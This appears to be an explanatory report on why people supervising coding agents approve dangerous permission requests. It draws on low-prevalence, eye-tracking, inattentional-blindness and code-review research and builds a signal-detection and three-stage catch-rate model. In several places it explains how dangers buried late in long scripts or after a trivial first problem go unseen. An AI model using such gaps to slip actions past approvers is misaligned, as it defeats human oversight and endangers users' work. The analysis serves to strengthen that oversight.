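Many of the practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed and surveyed in 2026 described only glancing at permission requests. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. Some looked for particular details, such as the file name (31.8%) or the command or title (25.2%). Respondents could choose several answers, so these groups overlap.

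About 77% also said they checked more closely when an agent wanted to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% said they did so when a request was unexpected. This is a sensible way to divide limited attention, but a person has to notice at first glance that a command deletes something before deciding to read it closely.

A third of respondents admitted that they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike: "So after that, I stopped caring." The same person saw no way to go through every request. Another interviewee said that reading and answering each one was exhausting.

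Deadlines had a similar effect. One interviewee often approved requests without much thought because they were "in a rush to deliver something". Another, with three hours left to deliver, would read nothing, test the result and ship it if it worked. A rested developer who has never seen an approval request can feel this kind of haste just as strongly, so it is distinct from tiredness and habit.

Some of the 47.7% of practitioners who say they read carefully probably overestimate their own care. In Anthropic's experiment, only 13.6% of testers denied a clearly dangerous command. The comparison is imperfect, because the two groups are different and people can read a command without recognising the danger in it. The survey sample consisted of volunteers, many of them recruited through professional contacts and social media, and it may overrepresent people with strong views about permissions.

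Salerno and colleagues conclude that if people click "allow" because they are tired or in a hurry, software that learns their preferences from those clicks will keep repeating decisions that nobody really made.

### Tiredness, habit or earned trust

In Anthropic's experiment, the catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Testers may have become tired, begun approving out of habit, or come to trust the agent after a long run of harmless requests.

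Fatigue has the weakest support. Anthropic reported the decline by number of requests, not hours worked, so the late group may not have been working for long. Fatigue is still possible, since Skinner and Giesbrecht describe a laboratory task in which detection declines within three minutes. But that task shows a new image about every second and demands unbroken concentration, while a coding session has natural pauses. The New York clinicians' responses also depended on the number of reminders they received per visit, not the number of patients they saw.

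Habit fits the decline better, because 50 similar boxes in a row give people many chances to develop an automatic response. It could also help explain why testers did so badly at the start. Someone who has used coding agents for months arrives with the habit already formed, whereas tiredness from earlier sessions should have worn off.

Trust is different because it can be a reasonable response to evidence. A tester might start out expecting one request in 20 to be dangerous, about as firmly as if they had already seen 20 requests. After 50 harmless ones, they should expect about one in 70. In the practitioner survey, 31.8% said they paid less attention once an agent had performed reliably several times.

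Still, trust of this kind can't easily explain why someone would approve a clearly dangerous command. To a person who had read and understood it, the command would be strong enough evidence to outweigh a favourable impression of the agent. Trust is a more plausible cause of the misses if it leads people to read less, in which case an approver who trusts the agent behaves just like one acting from habit.

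Testers caught 17% of the dangerous commands early in their sessions and 5% late. How often they denied harmless requests in the same sessions could help explain the drop. Anthropic hasn't published that rate, but suppose it was 3% early on. Different explanations for the drop would then predict different denial rates for harmless requests late in the session.

| What changed by late in the session | Harmless requests denied late |
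|---|---|
| Testers demanded more evidence before objecting | 0.5% |
| Testers stopped looking at about seven requests in ten | 0.9% |
| Testers became worse at recognising danger | 3% or more |

To separate the effects of fatigue, habit and trust in the agent, researchers would need to intervene partway through a session. A ten-minute break before the dangerous command should help tired testers most. A request with an unfamiliar layout should help those acting from habit. Testers who trusted the agent should become more careful after seeing it make a harmful mistake.

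The answer would matter most to people who supervise agents for hours at a time. For everyone else, the decline is the smaller part of the problem, because testers caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands even when they were fresh.

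## Why are rare dangers missed more often than common ones?

Most of Anthropic's testers missed a dangerous command even early in a session, when they had little reason to be tired. One reason may be that such commands were rare. People caught far more in the two smaller experiments, where dangerous requests were common.

Searchers miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists who study visual search call this the low-prevalence effect. If one bag in a thousand contains a gun, a screener is more likely to miss that gun than to miss any given gun when half the bags contain one. The screener may still miss fewer guns in total when guns are rare, because there are fewer to miss.

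### From volunteers to radiologists

In the best-known experiment, from 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures of overlapping objects, which resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the pictures did. The volunteers could look for as long as they liked, unlike the participants in Mackworth's clock test.

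Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* describes a similar experiment in which volunteers looked for the same guns and knives under two conditions. There were 20 threats among 40 bags in one and 20 among 1,000 in the other. Few professionals have time for an experiment with so many cases. Wolfe (2016) points out in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* that radiologists might read thousands of cases in a year, but not in an afternoon.

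In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested radiologists during their normal work. Over nine months, they added 100 mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, to the caseload of 14 breast-imaging radiologists at a large hospital. This raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising an inserted case. Nine months after this phase ended, six of them read all 100 mammograms in one session of about three hours, knowing it was a study.

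| | Clinic, about 1% with cancer | Study session, 50% with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases flagged | 20% | 27% |
| d′ | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| c | 0.2 | −0.3 |

The radiologists missed 15 cancers in the clinic. In the study session, all six readers found seven of them, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so the signs of cancer were visible.

The last two rows of the table are estimates from the overall rates. If the readings are treated as independent, the difference in d′ is about 1.4 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. The difference in c, which reflects radiologists demanding more evidence in the clinic, is better supported at almost three standard errors.

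Wolfe told WBUR (2011) that the 30% didn't reflect the radiologists' usual performance, because the researchers had deliberately included many difficult cases. The gap between 30% and 12% is the important result, but rarity may not explain all of it. Flagging a healthy case in the study session didn't call a patient back for more tests, so readers had less reason to avoid false alarms. Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. That makes lack of effort an unlikely explanation for the extra misses, but the radiologists may still have been more reluctant to raise false alarms there.

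Wolfe also reports similar effects among cytologists, who examine cells for signs of cervical cancer, and among newly trained airport screeners, whom Wolfe and three colleagues tested in 2013. The screeners had just learned to recognise threats, so they probably didn't miss them out of ignorance.

The largest body of data comes from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players search luggage for illegal items. In *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of these searches. Of the 78 illegal items in the game, 30 appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found those 30 only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The relationship was logarithmic, so each tenfold fall in frequency lowered the detection rate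 by roughly the same number of percentage points.

Players had few chances to learn what the rarest items looked like, so unfamiliarity probably contributed to the misses. Approvers would have the same problem, because even if one request in a hundred is dangerous, any particular kind of danger, such as uploading an access token to a shared computer, will be much rarer.

### Rare phishing emails

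Nearly all of this evidence comes from pictures, whereas an approval request is text. The closest experiment with text simulated an office job in which participants handled 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks, depending on the group. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate, and accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of prevalence, as it did in the airport game.

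Email is a useful comparison because the participants, like developers supervising an agent, had other work to do besides looking for attacks. But recognising a suspicious message takes less technical knowledge than working out what a shell command will do. None of the three experiments that measured how often people deny dangerous agent actions varied how common those actions were, so the effect of rarity on approvers is still an inference from other tasks.

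### A change in criterion, with little change in sensitivity

Rarity could make people worse at recognising a target or more reluctant to report one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues examined this question in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (July 2026), a meta-analysis, or statistical summary, of 62 comparisons from 29 earlier publications. Each comparison was between searches in which 1% to 30% of images contained a target and searches in which 40% to 60% did.

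Hedges' g measures the difference between the two prevalence conditions in units of standard deviation, and a value of 0.8 is conventionally large. The difference is the moderate-prevalence value minus the low-prevalence value. For the criterion, g was −1.80 (95% confidence interval −2.14 to −1.46), which means people demanded far more evidence when targets were rare. For sensitivity, g was 0.13 (−0.11 to 0.37), which is compatible with no change.

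When targets are rare, searchers tend to become like Ben, the imaginary approver who could recognise danger as well as Ana but seldom objected. Experience doesn't seem to prevent this, since Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices. They also found that the shift was larger when the gap in prevalence was larger.

The true average shift may be smaller than 1.80. Smaller, less precise studies found larger shifts. This can happen when journals reject small studies with unimpressive results, but Caruso and colleagues think the likelier reason is that small and large studies use different tasks. They also could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons they identified. On the other hand, when a study tested the same people twice without reporting how closely their scores were related, the researchers treated the two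 sets as independent, which makes g too small.

A future study should still find a shift in the same direction, but its size is hard to predict. Caruso and colleagues expect the next result to fall between −3.50 and −0.10, which could mean an enormous shift or a barely noticeable one. Prevalence was between 2% and 5% in most of the low-prevalence conditions and below 1% in few, so there is least evidence about targets as rare as cancers in a screening clinic.

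### Demanding more evidence and giving up sooner

A person searching a suitcase for weapons has to decide whether each object they look at is a weapon and when to stop looking. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, proposed that prevalence affects both decisions. When targets are rare, people demand more evidence before calling an object a target, and they also lower their quitting threshold, the point at which they give up and answer "nothing here".

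The evidence came partly from response times. As prevalence fell, people were quicker to answer that no target was present, but no quicker to report a target they had found. Sensitivity stayed the same. Giving up early doesn't necessarily reduce sensitivity, because it causes misses but also prevents false alarms, such as mistaking a hairdryer for a gun.

Eye-tracking studies also show people giving up early. Searchers look at fewer objects per image as targets become rarer, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. In a 2016 experiment by Peltier and Becker, where 10% of displays contained a target, participants never looked at the target in 76% of their misses. In the rest, they looked at it but didn't report it.

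An approver could likewise read a dangerous command and decide it is probably fine, or approve a long script without reading far enough to see the command. The log would record the same approval in both cases.

A third possible cause is a habit of giving the same response. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people who answer "absent" hundreds of times can become biased towards that answer and press the key too soon. In one laboratory search task, people caught such mistakes when they could correct their last answer. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe found in 2009 that people still often missed some types of rare target even when they could correct themselves, so hasty key presses can't be the whole explanation.

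Experiments with moving displays have challenged the idea that people miss rare targets mainly because they give up early. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, had 193 people search for a letter among similar shapes. Some saw a series of still displays for six seconds each. Others watched shapes drift continuously across the screen for 24 minutes and pressed a key whenever they saw the letter. This second group never had to report that the letter was absent, so they had no display to give up on.

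Participants found 48.4% of targets when targets were fairly common (in 40% of displays, or of six-second periods) and 43.5% when they were rare (10%). There was no sign that motion changed the size of this gap. If quitting early caused most of the gap, it should have shrunk when the shapes moved. Both groups saw the same number of displays or periods, so a longer session at low prevalence can't explain the gap either.

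In a second experiment, people searched for two letters at once, one common and one rare. Half the displays contained a target, so a general scarcity of targets gave participants no reason to give up early. They still missed the rare letters more often, finding 36.8% of them compared with 41.4% of the common ones.

Becker and colleagues propose that rarity raises an earlier threshold for how much an object must resemble the target, or stand out, before a person inspects it. This would explain why people overlook rare targets in moving displays and look at fewer objects in still ones.

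Their results make it hard to attribute the whole effect to quitting, but they are weaker evidence that quitting doesn't matter. The gap was only about five percentage points, far smaller than in the 2005 experiment, and the still displays stayed on screen for six seconds whatever people answered, so giving up early saved no time. Participants took part online without eye tracking, and some may have looked away. The experiment is a reason to doubt that keeping a request on screen longer would be enough to make approvers inspect it.

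### When missing most dangers is a sensible policy

Demanding more evidence for rare things is often reasonable. Evans and colleagues give the example of an apparent flying saucer, which is probably something else. Signal detection theory provides a way to calculate how much evidence an approver should demand, given how common danger is and how harmful each kind of error is.

Suppose every request gives the approver some impression of danger, x. For harmless requests, x follows a bell curve centred on −d′/2, and for dangerous ones, a bell curve of the same width centred on +d′/2. The approver denies a request when x is greater than the criterion, c.

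Let p be the prevalence of danger, M the cost of a miss and A the cost of a false alarm. Correct decisions cost nothing. If D(x) and S(x) are the heights of the dangerous and harmless curves at x, the expected cost of approving is proportional to p × D(x) × M, and the expected cost of denying is proportional to (1 − p) × S(x) × A. Denying is therefore the cheaper choice when

D(x)/S(x) > ((1 − p)/p) × (A/M)

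For two bell curves of equal width, the ratio on the left works out as e raised to the power d′x. Taking logarithms and dividing by d′ gives the value of x at which the two choices cost the same, which is the ideal criterion:

c = ln[((1 − p)/p) × (A/M)] / d′

The table shows the results for an approver with a d′ of 2.

| Share of requests that are dangerous | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Ideal c | Dangerous requests caught | Harmless requests denied |
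|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.0 | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 1 | 1.1 | 46% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 1 | 2.3 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 99 | 0.0 | 84% | 16% |

If misses and false alarms are equally bad, an ideal approver catches 84% of dangerous requests when half of all requests are dangerous, but only about 10% when 1% are. The approver is equally attentive and perceptive in both cases. Among 10,000 requests, 100 of them dangerous, this approver misses about 90 of the dangerous ones and raises about 5 false alarms. Keeping the criterion at zero, which is best when half the requests are dangerous, would reduce the misses to 16 but add almost 1,600 false alarms.

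If a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the same 90 misses under the strict criterion bring its total harm to the equivalent of about 8,900 false alarms, compared with about 3,100 for the zero criterion. A low catch rate is therefore sensible for trivial harms but a mistake for grave ones, so nobody can judge whether it is appropriate from the rate alone.

Searchers do seem to take a target's seriousness into account. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, Nakashima, Kobayashi and colleagues (2013) had ten radiologists and ten novices each search 2,000 lung scans for three kinds of abnormality. Air pockets, which are usually unimportant when they occur singly, appeared in 40% of the scans. Faint nodules that can be early cancers appeared in 8%, and cancers in 2%. The radiologists missed 4.3% of the air pockets but only 1.5% of the cancers, the reverse of the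 usual effect. The novices missed 6.7% of the air pockets and 11.5% of the cancers, although that difference could be due to chance.

The radiologists knew which abnormalities were serious, and may have searched harder for them or accepted weaker evidence of them. But the task was easy, with large and distinctive targets, and half the scans contained an abnormality. Nakashima and colleagues show that knowing what is serious can offset rarity under these favourable conditions. The mammogram readers also knew that cancer was serious, but they still missed more cancers in the clinic.

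The mammogram readers' criterion nevertheless rose by only about 0.4. By the formula, the ideal criterion rises by about 2.9 when prevalence falls from 50% to 1%, if d′ is about 1.6 and the relative harm of misses and false alarms stays fixed. The readers may have adjusted too little, or they may have considered a missed cancer far worse in the clinic than in a study session.

False alarms and misses may harm different people. A developer who denies a harmless command loses time immediately, but if a dangerous command deletes a shared branch, colleagues may lose their work. A criterion that suits the developer can therefore demand far more evidence of danger than is good for the company. Anthropic's testers are an extreme case because they lost nothing from a miss. If M is zero, the ideal criterion is infinite, and the approver loses least by approving everything.

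### What the formula implies for approvers

Claude Code users in general reject 3% of requests. If Anthropic's testers denied harmless requests at the same rate, their sensitivity (d′) was about 0.8 and their criterion (c) was about 1.5. According to the formula, that criterion would be ideal for someone who believed that 1% of requests were dangerous and that a miss was about 30 times as bad as a false alarm. A developer who risks a week's work to save a minute should be much less willing to approve requests.

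An approver with a d′ of 0.8 could catch more dangerous requests just by being more suspicious, but would also deny more harmless ones. To catch 84% of dangerous requests, they would have to deny nearly 60% of harmless ones, compared with 16% for an approver with a d′ of 2.

These figures are only illustrative, because the 3% comes from people working on their own projects, not from the testers. Some of those users' rejections were also of harmless commands, made because they wanted the agent to try another approach. The testers may have denied harmless requests far more or less often.

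The formula also shows how far growing trust in the agent could lower the catch rate during a session. Suppose again that 50 harmless requests changed a tester's expectation from one dangerous request in 20 to one in about 70. For someone with a d′ of 2, the ideal criterion would rise by about 0.6, which would lower the catch rate from 17% to between 5% and 6%, almost exactly the fall that Anthropic recorded. Testers could therefore have caught fewer dangerous commands because they had learned that danger was rare, without tiring or reading less. But the match depends on the assumed values. With a d′ of 0.8, the same change in expectation would lower the catch rate from 17% to about 0.5%.

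### What people learn when nothing goes wrong

Searchers can learn how common targets are from instructions or from experience, and instructions don't easily override experience. In *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* (Tai, Grange and Honey, 2026), 48 students played firefighters removing explosive cylinders from a virtual burning building. Some trained with an average of six explosive cylinders per building and others with two. Before the test, the researchers told them truthfully whether the number would change. Students who went from many hazards to few still removed more harmless cylinders than students whose number of hazards stayed the same. An approver used to a well-behaved agent might make the opposite mistake and stay relaxed after a warning that its next task is riskier.

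Immediate feedback makes people even more reluctant to report rare targets. In the meta-analysis, the shift in criterion was about one standard deviation larger when researchers told people after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Summaries at the end of a block of trials had no detectable effect, but all six comparisons that used them came from one publication.

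Nearly all the feedback approvers get suggests that approving was right, even when it wasn't. If they allow a harmless command, the agent carries on working. The same thing often happens if they allow a dangerous one, because a leaked access token doesn't stop the tests from passing and a deleted branch may go unnoticed for weeks. If they deny a command, they seldom learn what it would have done.

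Laboratory participants with full feedback learn about their misses. When researchers in some experiments exaggerated the number of misses, people became more willing to report a target. An approver's feedback understates misses, because some of them look like successes. This should make approvers require even more evidence before they flag a danger, but the experiments on agent approval haven't tested it.

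People who receive no feedback can react to rarity in the opposite way. In 2018, Levari and colleagues asked people to judge coloured dots, threatening faces and unethical research proposals. As examples of a category became rarer, people widened their idea of it. When there were fewer threatening faces, for instance, they began to call milder ones threatening. Psychologists call this prevalence-induced concept change. In signal detection terms, people's criterion falls, so they raise more alarms.

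Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, compared the two effects using a search task in which the target letter appeared in either 80% or 20% of displays. The 106 participants who received feedback after every trial missed more targets at the lower prevalence and gave up sooner. The 98 who received no feedback showed no reliable change in misses but raised more false alarms at the lower prevalence. Cox suggests that people without feedback suspect they are missing targets when they find so few, and compensate by accepting weaker evidence.

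Withholding feedback usually has a milder result. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments on spotting road hazards and cancerous blood cells in which the low-prevalence effect disappeared without feedback, and people didn't raise extra alarms. But sparse feedback doesn't guarantee protection at work. Radiologists get only partial feedback in the clinic, and the mammogram readers still missed more cancers there, presumably because years of practice had taught them how rare cancer is.

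So far, approvers' behaviour looks more like the low-prevalence effect than concept change. Claude Code users rejected fewer requests over time, and Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands later in their sessions. If people had widened their idea of a dangerous command, they should have rejected more requests and caught more of the dangerous ones. Concept change may be more likely when approvers judge overreach, because overreach is a matter of degree. A user whose agent no longer makes major mistakes could start objecting to small oversteps they used to allow.

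## How can a danger be on the screen and still go unseen?

An approval log can't show whether a person who missed a danger ever looked at it. Radiology has the same problem, because many tumours that radiologists miss are visible when someone looks at the image again. In the 1970s Harold Kundel, Calvin Nodine and their colleagues began tracking the eye movements of people reading X-rays to find out why they missed visible tumours.

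### What the eyes did before a miss

Kundel, Nodine and Carmody tracked clinicians' gaze as they searched chest X-rays for lung nodules, small round spots that can be early cancers. The researchers then sorted the missed nodules by how long the clinician had looked at them. According to *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*, a look counted if it fell within 2.8 degrees of the nodule, a little more than a thumb's width at arm's length. The cutoff between a short look and a long one was 600 milliseconds.

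| Kind of miss | What the eye tracker recorded | Share of misses |
|---|---|---|
| Search error: never looked at | No look at the nodule | about 30% |
| Recognition error: looked at but not recognised | Less than 600 milliseconds | about 25% |
| Decision error: recognised but dismissed | More than 600 milliseconds | about 45% |

*Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019) explains how eye movements can indicate why someone missed a nodule. A brief look at a nodule gives no sign that the person noticed it, while long or repeated looks suggest that it attracted attention and the person then made the wrong decision. By this measure, clinicians had looked at about 70% of the nodules they missed.

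The line between the last two categories is less certain, because an eye tracker records only gaze and researchers must infer the thought behind it. Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021), in *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"*, point out that some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others, so a single time limit will misclassify some misses. When one team asked radiologists to describe their search aloud, it counted fewer decision errors than the time limit had implied, apparently because some long looks involved no conscious decision.

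The shares also depend on the type of image. According to Wolfe, the three kinds of miss were traditionally about equally common in X-rays of bone, breast and lung. But many modern scans are stacks of images that the radiologist scrolls through, and for these *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* reports the same three kinds of miss in very different proportions. In virtual fly-throughs of the colon, most misses were recognition errors and almost none were search errors. In three-dimensional breast scans, readers had not looked at about half of the tiny calcium deposits they missed, but they had usually looked at the masses they missed. Decision errors are less common in lung scans than in chest X-rays, perhaps because overlapping tissue no longer obscures the nodule.

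People can't reliably say which kind of miss they have made. In an experiment that Wu and Wolfe describe, volunteers looked at a scene for three seconds and then clicked on 12 places where they thought they had looked. They did no better than when they guessed where someone else would have looked. Likewise, an approver who sincerely says "I read the whole script" may be describing what a sensible person would have done.

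### Finding one problem and missing the next

Sometimes a person misses a target because they have just found another. In the 1960s, radiologists noticed that they were more likely to overlook an abnormality after finding another in the same image. They called this "satisfaction of search", on the theory that finding something satisfies people, so they stop looking. That theory turned out to be mostly wrong, so psychologists now prefer the name "subsequent search misses".

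Researchers test for the effect by showing people two versions of an image, identical except that one has an added target, and comparing how often people find the original target in each. Radiologists reading chest X-rays in such tests spent as long on images with two abnormalities as on images with one. In laboratory searches for the letter T among shapes like the letter L, people also usually kept looking after finding the first T. People who searched for less time after their first find missed more of the remaining targets, so quitting early contributes, but it can't explain most of the misses.

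Adamo and colleagues review two other explanations. Finding a target may prepare people to see more of the same kind. In a simulated baggage search with nearly 100 types of target, people missed fewer second targets when the two were alike, although they still missed some when the two were identical. The first target may also take up attention and memory the searcher needs to find the next. People found more second targets when the first disappeared from the screen after they found it, which supports this second explanation. None of the three explanations covers all the results.

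Early studies also overestimated the effect. People tend to find the easier of two targets first, so second targets are harder on average. Comparing them with single targets of every difficulty makes finding the first target look more harmful than it was. In one set of data, the usual calculation gave an effect of 1.63 standard deviations. Comparing each second target with the same target shown alone reduced this to 1.50, and a later method that allowed for other biases reduced it further, though the effect remained statistically significant.

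Approvers have an advantage over radiologists, who need to find every abnormality in an image, because denying a request over one serious danger also stops everything else in it. A missed danger is more likely to get through when the first problem the approver finds is trivial. For example, a developer might notice that a script creates a folder with a misspelled name and tell the agent to fix it. When the corrected script comes back, the developer checks the spelling and approves it without considering another command in the script, which empties a shared directory.

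### The gorilla in the lung scan

People can also miss something conspicuous because they are looking for something else, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe demonstrated it in 2013 with 24 experienced radiologists, who searched five lung scans for nodules. The last scan contained an inserted picture of a gorilla that faded in and out over five slices. The gorilla was 48 times the size of an average nodule, according to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*.

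Twenty of the 24 radiologists didn't report the gorilla, and 12 of those 20 had looked directly at it. They spent an average of almost six seconds on the slices that contained it, and about a third of a second looking at the gorilla itself. Most of these misses were recognition errors by Kundel's rule. The radiologists were looking for small, round, white spots, and the gorilla was large, irregular and dark.

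A gorilla is a poor model for a real medical finding, because radiologists have no reason to expect one in a lung, but more realistic experiments have produced similar results. Radiology Today describes one in which radiologists concentrating on lung nodules often missed a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Radiologists found these abnormalities easily when asked to look for them.

People can miss something even when they know it might be there. Wu and Wolfe describe a laboratory task in which volunteers looked for three specific pictures and also for anything in three broad categories, such as animals or hats. They found the specific pictures easily but missed more than 30% of the category targets. An approver who checks that a script edits the right file while also watching for "anything dangerous" has a similar task.

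Experience does not reliably prevent this kind of miss. The radiologists in the gorilla experiment did slightly better than the novices, none of whom noticed the gorilla. But *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* (2023) concludes that expertise can also increase inattentional blindness.

Inattentional blindness also occurs with text. In *Don't blink*, Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021) gave 90 physicians four written radiology reports and 12 minutes to list the abnormalities and suggest what to do next. One report contained a sentence that didn't belong there. Forty-four physicians saw a line from the television series *Doctor Who*, and 75% of them noted it. The other 46 had a normal eye examination result in the middle of a description of the patient's bones, and only 21.7% noted it.

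The physicians may have noticed more than they wrote down, since few people would list a normal eye examination as an abnormality. But colleagues whom the researchers had asked to look for the inserted sentence found it easily. Someone reading for another purpose could still easily miss it. Developers usually read an approval request to find out whether it will move their work forward.

### How people read code

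In attention truncation, unlike inattentional blindness, the reader stops before reaching the danger. This matters most for material that people read in order. Eye-tracking research reviewed in *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) found that people read code less strictly in order than prose. They return most often to the places where one piece of code calls another, and they look longer at long or unusual words. A striking command far down a script might therefore attract attention before the reader has read everything above it. But in the study that compared code with prose, the code fit on one screen, so no one could miss part of it by failing to scroll.

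Fregnan and colleagues tested longer material in a study of code review, in which developers check a colleague's changes before adding them to a project. Review tools usually list the changed files in alphabetical order. In an online experiment, 106 participants, most of them professional developers, reviewed five short files. The first and last files each contained one defect, and the researchers swapped these two files for about half the participants. One defect was a condition that failed to cover a documented case, and the other was a missing "break" instruction that let the program run on into the wrong step.

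| Defect | Found when in the first file | Found when in the last file |
|---|---|---|
| Uncovered case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing "break" | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The difference for the uncovered case is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.011), but the difference for the missing "break" could easily be (p = 0.35). Later papers sometimes turn this into a general rule. For example, *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) states that participants were 64% more likely to detect bugs in the first file, but the original figure is a 64% reduction in the odds of finding one of the two defects when it came last.

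Reviewers seem to have paid less attention to the last file without ignoring it. It was on their screens for an average of 6.1 minutes, compared with 8.6 for the first. Only 106 of the 372 people who opened the experiment finished it and met the researchers' standards, so the results exclude anyone who gave up halfway through the files, the most extreme form of truncation. Most participants didn't think a file's position had affected them, which is another reason to distrust what people say about their own reading.

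The experiment showed no sign of subsequent search misses. Of the 52 people who found the uncovered case, half also found the missing "break", compared with 44% of those who missed the uncovered case. But careful reviewers are more likely to find both defects, which could hide a small effect.

Records of real projects, like the experiment, show that files appearing later in a review get less attention, but they provide less evidence of harm. Fregnan and colleagues examined 219,476 proposed changes to popular Java projects and found that later files received fewer comments, even after accounting for the size of the change and whether the file was a test. Rahman and colleagues studied 182 projects and found that 56.7% of files in first position needed a bug fix the next time someone changed them, compared with 61.5% of files in thirtieth position.

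That difference is statistically tiny, and inattention may not be the cause. A file can be thirtieth only in a change of at least thirty files, and very large changes had above-average bug rates. The same study offers better evidence that reviewers pay less attention to each file when a change has more of them. Each additional file lowered the odds that any given file would get a comment by 8.7%, so ten more files would lower them by about 60%.

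Agent requests usually differ from these code reviews in length and purpose. Many are a single line, which leaves little to cut off, and others are long scripts. Approvers are also usually in the middle of other work, whereas code reviewers have set time aside, so approvers may well stop reading sooner.

### Reviewers who know what to look for

A person can read something to the end without recognising the danger in it. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* by Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), 146 participants reviewed code for managing employees' holidays. The code contained one of two security flaws, both caused by failing to check what a user had entered. One was SQL injection, a well-known flaw in which a program inserts the user's text directly into a database command. The other, less familiar flaw was that the program accepted a number without checking that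 it was within a sensible range.

After the review, the researchers told everyone that the code contained a security flaw, without saying what it was, and invited them to look again.

| | Textbook flaw (80 people) | Less familiar flaw (66 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Found in the first review | 65% | 21% |
| Found only after the warning | 16% | 11% |
| Never found | 19% | 68% |

The two versions of the code were almost equally long, so the gap in the first row probably reflects whether people recognized the danger rather than how far they read. The second row is harder to interpret because everyone who looked again had also received the warning, and some may have benefited from the second look rather than the warning.

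A later experiment removed that difficulty by giving some people the instruction before they started. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people to review code with two security flaws: it recorded sensitive information in an error message, and it protected passwords with an outdated method. Of the 33 people who received no special instruction, 3% found the first flaw and 21% found the second. Of the 41 who were asked to focus on security, 46% found the first and 61% found the second. Adding a checklist brought no clear further gain, even when it was tailored to the code.

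A one-sentence instruction therefore made a large difference, which suggests that many reviewers had the necessary knowledge but weren't using it. Their explanations support this. Uninstructed reviewers who missed the error message most often said they had been concentrating on something other than security. But about half of the instructed reviewers still missed the message, and those who missed the outdated password method mostly said they didn't know enough to recognise it, which telling them to look for danger can't fix.

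The instruction may also have lowered reviewers' criterion, which the catch rates alone can't separate from better recognition.

### A model with three stages

The radiologists' three kinds of miss suggest a simple model of approval. To catch a danger, an approver has to read far enough to reach it, recognise it, and then deny the request:

catch rate = chance of reading that far × chance of recognising the danger × chance of denying

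The second chance applies only to people who have reached the danger, and the third only to those who have recognised it.

Suppose the danger is on line 30 of a script, and an approver reading from the top has a 97% chance of continuing after each line. To reach line 30, they have to continue 29 times, and the probability of that is 0.97²⁹, or about 0.41. If they recognise the danger 70% of the time when they reach it, and deny the request 80% of the time when they recognise it, the catch rate is 0.41 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 23%. These numbers are invented, as are those in the table below, which shows what happens when one of them changes.

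| | Reaches the danger | Recognises it | Denies | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger on line 30 | 41% | 70% | 80% | 23% |
| Danger on line 1 | 100% | 70% | 80% | 56% |
| Perfect recognition | 41% | 100% | 80% | 33% |
| Always denies what they recognise | 41% | 70% | 100% | 29% |

This approver stops reading before line 30 more often than not, so the most effective remedy is a shorter request, or one that puts the most consequential action first. A course on shell commands would help much less, because the approver usually wouldn't reach the dangerous command. But everyone who reads a one-line request reaches the danger, so knowledge of shell commands or a reminder to look for danger could raise the catch rate from 56% to as much as 80%.

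Neither remedy helps an approver who recognises the danger but approves anyway. They may think the user wanted the action, or they may have a deadline and decide to take the risk. Changing what they gain or lose by approving is more likely to influence them, since it affects how much evidence they demand before they object.

In a 2014 study reported by Diagnostic Imaging, Rubin and colleagues measured the first stage separately from the other two in radiologists who searched lung scans for nodules. The scans contained 157 nodules. One radiologist's gaze came close to 100 of them, and the radiologist reported 47 of those. Another's gaze came close to 124, of which the radiologist reported 103. Better recognition would have helped the first radiologist more than a wider search, because matching only the second's recognition rate would have raised their count to about 83, while matching only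 the second's search would have raised it to about 58.

Wider coverage isn't always better. The radiologists in that study looked at only about a quarter of the lung on average, yet their gaze landed near three-quarters of the nodules, because experts know which areas they can skip. Some approvers may skim a script just as efficiently by looking for commands that delete or send something. The model represents approvers as reading every line in order, so its estimate of these approvers' catch rate would be too low.

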